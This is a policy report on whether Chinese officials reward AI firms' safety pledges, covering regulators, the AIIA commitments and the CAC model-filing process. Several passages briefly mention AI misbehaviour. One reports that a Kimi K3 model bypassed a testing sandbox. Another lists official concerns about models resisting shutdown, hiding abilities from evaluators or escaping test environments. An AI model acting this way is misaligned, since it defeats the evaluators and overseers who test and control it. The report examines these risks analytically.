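# Official endorsement and regulatory favor as rewards for AI safety commitments by Chinese firms

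## The regulators, the firms and what each side can offer

Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai build China's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) models in a market that the state oversees closely. A developer needs official approval before it can release a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials also have discretion over benefits such as a quick review, a grant, a seat on the committee that drafts technical rules, or an audience with the president. This report calls these benefits "official favor."

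Several of the same companies have made safety commitments, which are published promises to test for, disclose or limit dangers from their models beyond what the law requires. The best known is a pledge that an industry alliance issued in 2024. If officials reward such promises and firms behave differently as a result, Beijing already runs an incentive scheme for AI safety. Foreigners who hope to bring Chinese firms into safety agreements would then have to work with or around that scheme. A signature on a pledge means much less if officials reward something else.

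### The bodies a developer deals with

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most, because it decides whether a generative AI service may open to the public. It wrote and enforces most of the country's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labeling of AI-made content. It is also an organ of the Communist Party, with a more direct connection to the top leadership than most regulators have. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now. Developers deal with the CAC mainly through filing, the assessment and registration of a service before launch. A developer must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with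 a provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both regulates and promotes the technology industry. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, leads on industrial uses of AI, and took charge of the 2025 regulation on ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science and technology. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to an MIIT official cited in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). A research institute under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of its technical work. CAICT helps write standards, and it tests and certifies developers' products.

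CAICT also led the group of institutions that launched the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) in October 2017, and it runs the alliance's secretariat. New America's *Translation* (2019) describes the AIIA as an apparent "pseudo-official organization". In 2019 it had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, among them Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The alliance controls membership, rank and the wording of industry promises, but it cannot license a model or fine a company. Its 2019 draft pledge had 18 articles on matters such as human control, privacy and fairness, and set no penalty for breaking them. Still, a firm that declines an AIIA pledge is declining an invitation from an institute of the ministry that oversees its industry, so calling the pledges "voluntary" may overstate a firm's freedom to refuse.

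Technical rules come largely from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It drafts the standards for how developers must test their models, and since 2024 it has issued a yearly framework on AI risks. According to SESEC (2024), a European office that follows Chinese standardization, TC260 reports to the CAC, the Standardization Administration and MIIT. The CAC appears to have the most control, since Wang Jingtao, who chaired the committee in March 2026, was also a deputy director of the CAC (SESEC, 2026).

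Companies can influence this work, within limits. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 framework's acknowledgments list Alibaba and Huawei, and ten days after the framework's release TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard based on it. But no developer is among the leaders of the committee's new working group on AI safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, chairs the group, and the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response center, a police research institute and a state security-testing center.

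Foreigners often first encounter a different body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, centered on Tsinghua University and including CAICT. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It does not appear to test models itself, though some members do, and its exact tie to the state is unclear. People in China told Sheehan that it sits under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency that has informally coordinated AI policy since 2023. CnAISDA can give a developer contacts and some visibility abroad, but it makes no decisions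 that the developer's business depends on. Its diplomatic role may not last either, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* forecasts that a new world AI organization would take over that role.

### Why firms read signals as well as statutes

Chinese companies can learn only part of what they need to know from written law. Statutes leave gaps, and the officials and judges who fill them answer to superiors who expect them to follow the leadership's current priorities. Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policy therefore often overrides law where the law is vague, and that companies can learn even from the government's silence. Zhang's example is the variable interest entity, a chain of contracts that Chinese internet firms used to raise foreign capital despite restrictions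 on foreign investment. For about two decades the government neither allowed nor banned it. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control, but the final law of 2019 left the subject out, and many investors took the omission as permission to carry on.

Misreading the signals can badly damage a firm. In the early years of the consumer internet, when the leadership wanted innovation, regulators barely policed mergers among technology companies and imposed mild penalties when they did act. Between 2020 and 2022 they reversed course, bringing high-profile cases and imposing sanctions faster than American or European procedure would permit. The ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market in the summer of 2021. Two days later the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, of DiDi, and suspended the registration of new users. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade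 of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the CAC cited potential risks to data and national security without specifying them.

Regulation then began to loosen. The crackdown had frightened investors, the economy was weak, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had revealed an alarming gap with the United States in AI. The CAC proposed restrictive rules for generative AI in April 2023, but the final version, released that July, gave development and safety equal emphasis.

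A firm that has been through such a reversal has a reason to sign safety pledges whether or not it believes in them, because signing takes little effort and could help protect it in the next one. But attention to official signals can also work against safety. Since 2023 Beijing's strongest message has been to build and spread AI quickly, and a developer that follows the leadership's signals may conclude that delaying for testing is the greater risk to its standing.

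### What officials can grant, and what firms bring

The bodies that can help a developer do not all hold the same goods.

| Kind of favor | What the developer gets | Who can give or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Registration of a service for public use; clearance to release some models abroad | The CAC and its provincial offices; the Ministry of Commerce for exports |
| Speed | A shorter wait for the same permission | The offices that grant the permission |
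| Money | Investment, research funds, computing power, state contracts | The NDRC, the science ministry, state investment funds, government customers |
| Influence over rules | A drafting role or a committee seat | TC260, MIIT, CAICT |
| Recognition | Meetings with leaders, certificates, public praise | The party leadership, ministries, CAICT, the AIIA |
| Lenient enforcement | Warnings in place of penalties, room to experiment | The CAC and other enforcement agencies |

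Registration and meetings with the premier are the easiest of these to observe, because both leave a public trace. Speed is harder to judge, since an outsider seldom knows when a firm applied or how complete its papers were. It may still matter a good deal, because lawyers whom Zhang cites consider the security assessment for generative AI stricter and slower than the ordinary one for online services. Leniency is the hardest to document, because it consists of penalties that regulators don't impose, but it does have official backing in principle. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which new technology has room for error and correction.

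In return, firms offer officials the prospect of growth and technological strength, both of which support the party's claim to rule. They also have engineers who know the models, and Sheehan and Singer describe standards and evaluations as tools that the state hopes to develop jointly with leading technologists. Safety commitments have diplomatic value too. Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions, where a list of Chinese companies with safety commitments would be useful even if nobody checked whether the companies kept them.

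This mutual dependence limits what officials can credibly threaten. Zhang points out that the Chinese state invests in the AI industry, supplies it and buys from it, and infers that the state has no strong commitment to regulating the technology strictly. If that is right, officials who withdrew favor from a leading developer over a broken safety promise would hurt their own interests. They might do so after an accident, but it is less clear that they would over a missing test report.

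### Content security and frontier risks

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to very different problems. One is content security, which means keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of a model's output. Another is frontier risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or by escaping human control.

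China's binding AI rules grew out of content control. In 2018 the news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores over inappropriate content, which its owner, ByteDance, blamed on recommendation algorithms. The authorities required it to bring its output into line with socialist values. Sheehan and Singer identified control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI regulation up to October 2025, and did not expect that priority to change. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes key parts of the state's conception of AI safety as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

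Officials have nonetheless given frontier risks higher priority. TC260's first framework, in 2024, already included the risk of a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control, and in July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2026 framework is more concrete and lists, separately from illegal output, models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of test environments into real systems. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior.

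By Zhang's reasoning, a finished law is a more credible signal to developers than a policy statement, because it has survived bargaining among agencies that disagree. China has had such laws on content security for years, with registration required for market entry, but frontier risks appear mostly in frameworks, speeches and guidelines. The gap may narrow, as Sheehan expects the framework's list of risks to shape new batches of technical standards, and China tends to turn guidance into binding standards quickly. Once a test is legally required, though, running it no longer counts as a commitment beyond the law.

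A company can achieve one of these aims without making any progress on the other. A filter that blocks forbidden political statements does nothing to stop a model from finding a hole in a computer network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and an examination of the model's political answers would not have predicted it. A laboratory could also test carefully for help with biological weapons and still fail the CAC's content assessment. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members test both for output that harms the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the testing is sometimes hard to judge. Safety can also include ordinary product reliability. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false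 statements that a model presents as fact, among the concerns behind a new state-led benchmark. Readers therefore learn little from official praise for a company's "safety" unless they know what the company did to earn it.

### Three questions for each case

A favor works as a reward only if it leaves the firm better off than it would otherwise have been. Registration that any applicant can obtain by meeting the legal standard is closer to a right than a reward, and a certificate that every large company holds gives none of them an advantage over the others. A faster regulatory decision, or a role in drafting a rule that competitors must follow, is worth more.

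Officials also reward capability, loyalty and compliance with the law, often in the same firm at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a benefit depends on safety conduct. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was soon invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. The timing suggests that officials were recognizing the model's performance. A better test of whether safety commitments matter would be whether officials treat a firm that has made them differently from an equally capable firm that has not.

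A safety commitment does not by itself show that official endorsement or regulatory favor changed a firm's conduct. The firm may promise tests that it was already running, or publish a policy and release its models as before. Better evidence would be a new test, a delayed release or an unflattering disclosure that followed the incentive and for which the firm had no other strong reason. Pressure from foreign customers, a public scandal or the beliefs of the firm's own researchers could produce the same change.

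The fact that companies which sign pledges also do well does not prove that signing helps them. Suppose there are 100 large developers and 100 small ones, and that 90 of the large ones and 10 of the small ones sign a pledge. Officials ignore the pledge and give committee seats to 80 percent of large firms and 20 percent of small ones, because large firms have more engineers to spare. Then 74 of the 100 signatories hold seats (72 large firms and 2 small), compared with 26 of the 100 other firms (8 large and 18 small). Signatories are almost three times as likely to hold a seat, even though signing has no effect.

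Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were vice-chairs of the AIIA five years before the 2024 pledge, so their standing with the alliance cannot be a reward for signing the pledge. And if nearly every important developer signs, there are hardly any non-signers to compare them with. Stronger evidence that commitments earn official favor would be a written rule that ties a benefit to a safety measure, a firm that lost favor after breaking its commitment, or two similar firms that officials treated differently after only one made a commitment.

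## The AI Industry Alliance's safety pledge of 2024 and its 2025 revision

On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a six-clause pledge from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The social enterprise Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), called the pledge Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety to date. If officials reward safety commitments, the signatories should be among the first to benefit.

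Most of the country's leading developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). The younger model companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The other signatories were iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English copy in the online policy archive AGORA, lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". Moonshot and StepFun, two other prominent developers, are not on the list.

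### What the companies promised

In the first clause, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialized team and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. Each company also promises to set "realistic" baselines for risk and take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model openly. The pledge defines neither word, so each company decides what they mean. Still, the mention of open release is notable because several leading companies in the industry publish their model weights, the parameters that let anyone run and modify a model.

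In the second clause, companies promise to have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) before they release or update it. When testing large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could test all of this without checking whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

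The next two clauses deal with conventional security. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt customer data, restrict access to it and stop models from leaking it. Other commitments are to monitor their hardware and software, run regular penetration tests (attempts to break into their own systems) and plan how to respond to incidents. Most large software companies have commercial reasons to do these things anyway.

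In the fifth clause, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and describe each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They also promise to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means, but they do not promise to publish test results.

In the sixth clause, the companies commit to frontier safety research. They will assess risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings publicly. "Uncontrollable elements" is the 2024 text's closest reference to loss of human control, and the companies commit only to studying the problem.

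The pledge has no deadlines, outside auditor or penalties, and it doesn't say what a company must do if testing reveals a serious danger. An official could check whether a company has a safety team and a named leader, but violations of most of the other promises would be hard to prove. This limits the pledge's use as a basis for rewards, because officials can't reliably tell which companies keep their word.

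Some of the pledge also overlaps with existing law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's 2023 rules already required many public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release. The research on agents and the measures for open releases look more like additional commitments. The paper also quotes a stronger promise of continuous testing that includes "alignment checks", but those words do not appear in AGORA's copy, where the signatories promise testing only before a release or update.

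### How the pledge differs from the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the Chinese pledge. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the time, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and the number later reached 20. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, considers the Chinese pledge directly inspired by the Seoul commitments because the two texts have so much in common, including some identical language. Both cover red-teaming, transparency, internal safety structures and research.

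The Seoul commitments differ from the AIIA pledge mainly on risk thresholds. A Seoul signatory promises to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, then finds in testing that a new model does this and that no safeguard works. A Seoul signatory has promised to stop, but a company that signed only the AIIA pledge could still release the model, because it has promised only to have a process for dealing with risks and to tell the public about them.

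| | AIIA pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers | AIIA and CAICT, with backing from MIIT | British and South Korean governments |
| Chinese signatories | 17 companies | Z.ai at the summit; MiniMax and 01.AI later |
| Testing before release | Red-teaming, with priority for general abilities and use in selected industries | Assessment of severe risks from frontier models |
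| Risk threshold | A "realistic" baseline of the company's choosing | A level of severe risk that the company declares intolerable |
| If safeguards fail | No stated consequence | No development or deployment |
| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | A safety framework |
| Open release | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific promise |

Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. That explanation fits the official priorities of the period. Another possible, more mundane explanation is that 17 companies with very different businesses had to accept the same text, and vague promises are easier to agree on.

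Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although the organizers had approached others beforehand. In its newsletter on the first three months of 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories, and Zhang and colleagues identify the other two as MiniMax and 01.AI. Those two therefore joined between the summit and about the spring of 2025. All three companies also signed the AIIA pledge.

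In January 2025 Singer hoped that the domestic pledge would lead more Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit the following month. China had set a precedent in 2023, when it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration. But most of the 17 companies have so far made the domestic pledge instead of the international one. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not signed the Seoul commitments in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

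Signing the Seoul commitments also doesn't guarantee that a company will set thresholds. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies had done so. The Future of Life Institute, however, lists Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. The two may define "framework" differently. Some signatories outside China had also failed to publish, and Zhang and colleagues put the total at eight of the 20. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic, which has published a framework, dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate.

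### What changed in July 2025

CAICT presented a revised version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government-affiliated research institute. The audience included a vice-mayor of Shanghai, an official from an NDRC center and four Turing Award winners. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains the full text in Chinese and English.

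The first five clauses of the 2025 revision are almost the same as in 2024. In the sixth, companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as possibly referring to catastrophic misuse. But the clause names no particular weapon or capability, and the framework still has no threshold at which a company must stop.

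The revision also drops the 2024 references to bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. It gives more attention to people who misuse AI, but the reference to "uncontrollable elements" was the only passage that touched on AI systems escaping control. A few months later, TC260 added preventing loss of control to its own framework, so the omission does not seem to reflect a general official reluctance to discuss the subject.

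A new seventh clause, on international cooperation, commits companies to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, and support public education and training. The organizers seem to have cared about foreign opinion. In the Chinese version of the preamble, self-discipline is a key to winning the trust of society, while in the English version it is a foundation for winning the trust of "the international community". The promises were already of diplomatic use to the government, since CAICT could report in its statement that foreign participants at the conference greatly appreciated China's efforts to promote voluntary commitments by its leading companies.

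It is unclear which companies signed the new framework. According to Zhang and colleagues, five companies signed it that had not signed in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A published reply calls this highly misleading. According to the reply, the second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet signed because it described future tasks.

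CAICT's statement doesn't settle the matter. The framework consists of seven commitments, so "work plan" describes it poorly. But CAICT credits its launch to the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and names no company that signed. It refers to future work with "signing companies", which could mean the original 17. All three accounts could be partly right if only newcomers signed in July, because DeepSeek had already signed and would not have been among them. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it had turned away from safety commitments, and Beijing's later treatment of DeepSeek can't show how officials respond when a company abandons them.

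### CAICT's follow-up and the pledge on agents

Within weeks, CAICT asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT planned to compile the best practices as guidance for the industry. It also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the pledge lacked.

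DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had implemented the original commitments, according to the reply to AI Frontiers. These disclosures show that companies followed up on the pledge to some extent after the signing ceremony. But the companies were describing their own work, and the disclosures would suggest that the pledge had an effect only if they included a team or a test that did not exist before December 2024.

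For the next stage, CAICT promised to combine disclosure with testing and verification, which it has the means to do. The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025 and rated two as high risk. But CAICT conceals the developers' identities in most of its published results, so a signatory can't easily use a good result to attract customers, and a bad result does little damage to its reputation.

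The alliance returned to agent safety in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on it. At about the same time, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in OpenClaw, an open-source agent spreading rapidly in China. AI Safety in China reports that the AIIA then collected best practices from cloud providers and ran security tests. In March it advised organizations to monitor agents for abnormal behavior and to shut down risks as soon as they appeared. Alarm over OpenClaw probably prompted this activity more than the new pledge did. Even so, companies that had already worked with the alliance on agents were well placed to influence its advice.

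### What signing brought the companies

The clearest benefit of signing was publicity. Signatories appeared on an officially backed list of responsible developers, in Chinese and English, and CAICT then promoted the commitments to a prominent international audience. This publicity may have helped start-ups seeking foreign customers more than it helped Alibaba or Huawei, which were already well known abroad.

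Signing also gave companies a reason to be in regular contact with CAICT. That could be valuable, because an institute that collects best practices has to choose which companies' practices to include. If its choices later become standards, some companies will already comply while their competitors have to adapt. Singer points out that the alliance's work has foreshadowed regulation before, as with its joint pledge of 2019. However, the alliance's long-standing vice-chairs had little need to sign a pledge to gain access, so any benefit would have gone mainly to younger companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax.

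The pledge offers signatories no tangible benefits such as faster registration, funding, computing power or lighter inspections. The premier's invitation to DeepSeek's founder in January 2025 came a month after the company signed, but 16 other companies had also signed. Around that time, the government also announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund, which Singer describes as support for the industry in general.

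Moonshot and StepFun were not among the original 17 signatories, yet both were still releasing models in 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis counted them among China's nine leading AI developers that autumn. Their absence from the list evidently did not shut them out of the market, though they could have suffered less visible losses, such as a slower review or a missed committee seat. The two firms are only a rough test of whether companies were penalized for not signing. The alliance may never have invited them in 2024, or they may have been among the five companies reported to have joined in 2025. The published list named only the "first companies to sign", so a company could be missing from it without having refused.

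Signing such a vague document places little burden on a company, and officials have no obvious reason to reward it much. An invitation backed by MIIT is also awkward to refuse, so widespread participation is very weak evidence of the companies' interest in safety.

### What the companies have published since

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports the totals from a SemiAnalysis review of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, seven of which had signed the 2024 pledge. SemiAnalysis looked for a published safety-test result that it could match to each model.

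| Safety information found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published test result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The timing of test results matters most for models with open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, so a result published a month later comes too late to inform their decision to download it. Of the 31 published results, 22 came out after the model's launch.

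The count has important limits as a measure of safety. It covers only what companies published, and they may have run many more tests in private. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks without releasing the results. Counting releases may also make the industry look worse than it is, because a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model. A count by company gives a somewhat better picture. In a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

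The totals also can't show whether the pledge affected disclosure, because they begin in 2021, almost four years before the companies signed, and combine signatories with non-signatories. If nearly all of the 31 results came from signatories in 2025 and 2026, the pledge might have had a real effect despite the overall share of 3.6 percent. If the results were spread evenly across the years and companies, it would be hard to argue that the pledge had any effect.

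The low rate of publication does not prove that companies broke their promises, because they committed to testing before release but not to publishing the results. The 813 releases without any safety disclosure are harder to reconcile with the fifth clause, in which companies promised to inform the public of potential risks. But a company could argue that a general warning in its service agreement is enough, and the wording of the clause would support that argument.

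American companies have a mixed record on similar promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including ones on red-teaming, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

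These scores are not directly comparable with the Chinese figures. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit if it had disclosed enough about a practice, while SemiAnalysis looked for separate evidence on every model. The White House commitments also included public reporting of safety evaluations, which the AIIA pledge does not include. In both studies, a company that did the work but did not disclose it would get no credit.

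The Chinese pledge was better designed for follow-up, because CAICT asked its signatories for details within three months, whereas the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment about six months after making it, in a form that outsiders can verify. The Chinese companies' disclosures of July 2025 came close to that schedule. Verification is harder, because outsiders can't learn from a description of a safety team whether the team tested a particular model or what it found.

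## Filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration

Unlike the AIIA pledge, the CAC's filing procedure lets officials test a generative AI service before it opens to the Chinese public. A developer can't legally launch a public chatbot without completing the filing, so a quicker or easier process would be a valuable reward for safety commitments.

### Which services must file

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through an interface (API) that lets other software use the model. Article 17 requires a provider to conduct a security assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties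 or the capacity for social mobilization".

Officials appear to read this vague phrase broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and concludes that the filing requirement generally applies to all public-facing chatbots and image generators. It may also apply to some products intended only for businesses. A laboratory or company that does not offer its model to the mainland public is exempt.

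Two other procedures have similar names. Providers must also file their algorithms under older rules, a step Bit Wise describes as relatively easy and largely a formality. The register for these filings held 5,822 algorithms in November 2025, about two-thirds of them for generative AI services, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). The other procedure, registration, is for apps that directly use an already filed model. The local CAC office handles registration, and the apps' makers don't have to submit a security assessment report.

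### From the provincial office to a filing number

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in the southern city, sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC office in its province and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It assesses the service internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
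4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's safety. If the model passes, the office forwards the case to the central CAC. Otherwise the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
6. The central CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

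The company must describe its algorithm, training data and content moderation. It also submits the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials receive test accounts with and without the company's additional moderation, so they can see what the model produces by itself and what a customer would see after filtering.

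The CAC has not published the questions its testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main concern. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies. The process can take several rounds, in which the company retrains the model until officials are satisfied. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some may be stuck in this loop for a long time.

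Filing typically takes two to five months, but the time varies widely between cases, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. A wait of several months hurts a developer whose competitors may release better models in the meantime.

Experts disagree about whether filing amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes Zhang as saying that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, while Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, at least for that province, because a company receives its number only after two levels of government have reviewed the model. Practice may have been looser elsewhere or in earlier months, since Bit Wise's sources sometimes contradicted one another and described a process that kept changing.

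### What a company can't do without filing

A company that launches a public service without the required filing risks losing access to its customers. For violations that other laws don't cover, the Interim Measures allow officials to warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

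App stores can also enforce the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that in July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling the developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China. The removal came two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and the store cited earlier rules on deepfakes.

Filing also affects sales to other companies. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a provider that builds its service on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has completed filing. A developer without a filing could therefore lose business from companies that make public chatbots, even if it does not plan to launch its own. Once a service is live, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

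A developer can still do research, use its model internally and sell some products to businesses while it waits. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first, although some overseas releases now need separate clearance.

### How many services have filed

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing.

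Filings have accelerated. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* puts the total number of completed filings at 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts it at 748 a year later. The monthly average was about 20 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026.

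With so many services on the list, a filing number does little to distinguish one developer from another. The government publishes only successful filings, so the figures don't show how easy the process is. The increase could be due to officials working faster, more companies applying, or both.

The registry also contains little information about individual models. ChinaTalk notes that it generally doesn't list updates to model versions. A company must assess its service again after an important update, but it can do so in-house. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the registry whether officials have tested a more capable successor to a model that completed filing a year earlier.

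### The 31 risks and the pass marks

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first detailed technical requirements, TC260-003, in February 2024. Companies are to assess their services against its provisions and submit the results when they file. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. The new standard is formally only recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

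Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Companies must write a bank of test questions that covers them all, with a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
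| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial information | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must have at least 2,000. The company must update the bank at least once a month. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

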